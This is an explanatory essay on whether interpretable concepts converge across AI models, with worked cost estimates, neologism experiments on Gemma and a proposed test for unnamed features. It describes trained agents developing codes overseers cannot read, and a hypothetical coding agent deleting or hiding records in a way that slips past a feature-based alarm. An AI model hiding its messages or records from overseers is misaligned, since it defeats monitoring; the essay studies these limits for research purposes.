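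The second answer changes the premise, however. The evidence supports the claim that researchers have mostly found agreement on familiar concepts well, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that models agree mostly on familiar concepts. The weaker claim is a reason not to count on convergence yet, but not a reason to expect it to fail for chess engines, protein models or systems that prove theorems.

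The third premise isn't quite right either, because shared features can help researchers find the unshared ones. If a tool can recognise the features that most models have, researchers can subtract them and study the rest. The rest will include noise and artefacts as well as unfamiliar concepts, but there will be less to search than in the whole model.

### What convergence is worth in each case

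The value of convergence depends on whether a concept is shared and whether it is legible:

| | Shared across models | Specific to one model |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible** | Researchers can reuse a known explanation after a quick check | Researchers can explain the concept but must first notice it |
| **Not legible** | Researchers can decipher the concept once and reuse the result | Researchers must decipher the concept afresh in every model that has one |

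Convergence does little to reduce the work of explaining a shared concept such as deception, because people already understand it. Researchers still have to find the concept in each model, though, and a company that releases a new model every few weeks would have to do so repeatedly. Knowing roughly where to look, and having a tested set of examples, could determine whether an audit is finished before the release.

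Convergence is little direct help with a legible concept that only one model has, such as a watermark in its training pictures, but comparing models can draw attention to such a concept. For example, the copyright feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in one of OpenAI's models was easy to understand, but nobody had thought to look for it.

Convergence would be most valuable for shared concepts that nobody yet understands. If people learned such a concept from one model, they could recognize it in the others. Researchers could also look for inputs that activate the matching features in all the models, which would help separate the concept from one network's quirks. They could start with features that recur, because a feature found in only one model may be an accident of training or of the method used to find it.

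Shared illegible concepts can also be dangerous. Pierucci and colleagues discuss AI agents trained to cooperate. In earlier work by Kottur and colleagues, such agents developed codes that were nearly perfect for their task but hard for people to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents that started with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only task success. Agents could therefore come to share distinctions that their overseers miss, even when their messages look like ordinary language. This would pose the same problem of interpretation as convergence between separately trained models, but it would not be evidence of such convergence, because agents trained together are not independent.

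Convergence does not help interpret illegible concepts that are specific to one model. If most of the concepts behind superhuman performance are like this, the pessimistic argument is right, and each new model will take almost as much work to interpret as the last.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to decipher 1,000 unfamiliar features in each of five models, and each feature takes 10 hours. Suppose also that every feature is either in all five models or in only one. The researchers then decipher each shared feature once and every other feature separately:

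| Features shared by all five models | Hours on shared features | Hours on the others | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 45,000 | 46,000 |
| None | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

In general, with N features per model, M models, h hours per feature and a shared fraction s, the total is

hours = h × N × [s + M(1 − s)]

The proportion saved is s(1 − 1/M), where s is the proportion shared and M is the number of models. With 80 per cent sharing, it is 64 per cent for five models and approaches 80 per cent as more are added. Convergence therefore saves a larger proportion when there are more models to examine.

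These totals leave out the time needed to find matching features. If checking for a feature takes an hour in each of the other four models, that adds 4,000 hours. The total rises to 22,000 hours with 80 per cent sharing and to 50,000 with 10 per cent, which is no better than deciphering everything separately. With no sharing, the researchers would waste 4,000 hours looking for matches. Checking saves time only if the shared fraction is greater than the time per check divided by the time needed to decipher a feature, which is 1/10 here.

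The example can also show how much the pessimistic argument matters. Suppose the 80 per cent of features that are shared are easier to read and take 5 hours each, while the others take 30. The average is still 10 hours, so deciphering everything separately still takes 50,000 hours. Reusing the shared explanations reduces this to 4,000 + 30,000 = 34,000 hours, a saving of 16,000 instead of 32,000. In this case, the link between sharing and legibility halves the benefit of convergence.

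Convergence doesn't make a concept understandable. If half of each model's 1,000 features are alien, nobody will be able to explain those 500, however many of them recur across models. Convergence would only spare researchers who fail to explain a shared feature in one model from trying again in the other four.

### New words for machine concepts

Some approaches to interpretability don't need models to share concepts. Hewitt and colleagues propose treating interpretability as a problem of communication and inventing words for concepts that people or machines lack. A good new word, such as *doomscrolling*, is specific enough to be informative but general enough to be useful in many situations. A new word can also keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches a familiar human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", for example, and Hewitt and colleagues would give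 its concept a new name because it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment.

They tried this with Google's Gemma:

1. They added a word to Gemma's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers to represent it.
2. They had Gemma write several answers to each of many requests and rate them.
3. They put the new word into the requests and adjusted only its numbers, so that it made Gemma's highest-rated answers more likely and its lowest-rated ones less likely.

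The word thus came to mean good by Gemma's own standard. When asked for "extremely" good answers, Gemma gave ones it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. But the word worked sensibly with *not*, even though the two had never appeared together in training. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest.

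Hewitt and colleagues stress that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it. They expect new words to work for concepts that are just beyond what people know and that someone could learn with help. The method therefore suits superhuman concepts better than alien ones.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain its new words. They first trained words for seven simple kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. On average, a word moved a small Gemma model 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. They then asked Gemma questions about each word, used a stronger model to summarise its answers as an instruction, and replaced the word with that instruction. The instructions moved Gemma 83 per cent of the way on average, so its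 explanations were mostly accurate. The first synonym Gemma gave for each word moved it only 25 per cent of the way.

Gemma suggested one strange synonym, *lack*, for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call *lack* a "machine-only synonym" for brevity.

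This is a small case of two models sharing something people would not have expected. It is weak evidence of convergence because both models come from Google and the experiment was informal. The concept is also not alien, since people understand brevity and only its connection with *lack* is odd.

In a harder test, which came closer to a machine concept, the researchers trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this property, but they could hardly recognise it by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent when given five examples instead. So a word can give people some control over a property that they can't see for themselves.

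The numbers that represent a new word work only in the model that learned them. But researchers could use the examples that define the word to train a corresponding word in another model and compare the effects. A model may not pick up a new word from context. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved the quality of machine translation on average.

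### Testing a concept without naming it

Pierucci and colleagues suggest postponing the question of what a representation means. Researchers can first identify it by its location, its geometry or the procedure that finds it, just as astronomers can give an object a catalogue number before they know what it is. A representation would be a candidate for an alien concept if researchers could find it reliably, changing it affected what the model does, and attempts to describe it kept failing or giving different answers while the representation itself stayed stable.

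Suppose that a feature, X, is often active shortly before a coding agent deletes its records. A test could go as follows, with invented figures:

1. Choose the outcome to measure, here the share of tasks in which the agent deletes records. It is 20 per cent normally.
2. Change X to a level that is typical of harmless tasks. Setting it to zero may not be the same as removing the concept. Deletions fall to 3 per cent.
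3. Make equally large changes in random directions. Deletions stay at 19 per cent, so the effect isn't just general disruption.
4. Repeat the test on new tasks without changing the procedure, because a search through thousands of features will turn up some striking effects by luck.

To weigh the results, Pierucci and colleagues suggest comparing two statistical models, one with only general disruption and one that also includes a specific effect of X. If the results are 20 times as probable under the second model (a Bayes factor of 20), that would be good evidence that X matters, but it would not show what X means.

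A company could then use X as an alarm without knowing what it represents. If X recurred in the next model, researchers could reuse the tasks and the test, so convergence would save work even if they still couldn't interpret X.

This is still a proposal, and the alien concepts that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical. It also has a limit that a bigger experiment wouldn't remove. Somebody has to choose the outcome, and will usually choose one that people already recognise as harmful, so the test would miss a feature whose harmful effects nobody had thought to measure. And because nobody knows what X distinguishes, nobody can predict when the alarm will fail. It might work on every task in the test but fail to go off when the agent hides its records instead of deleting them.
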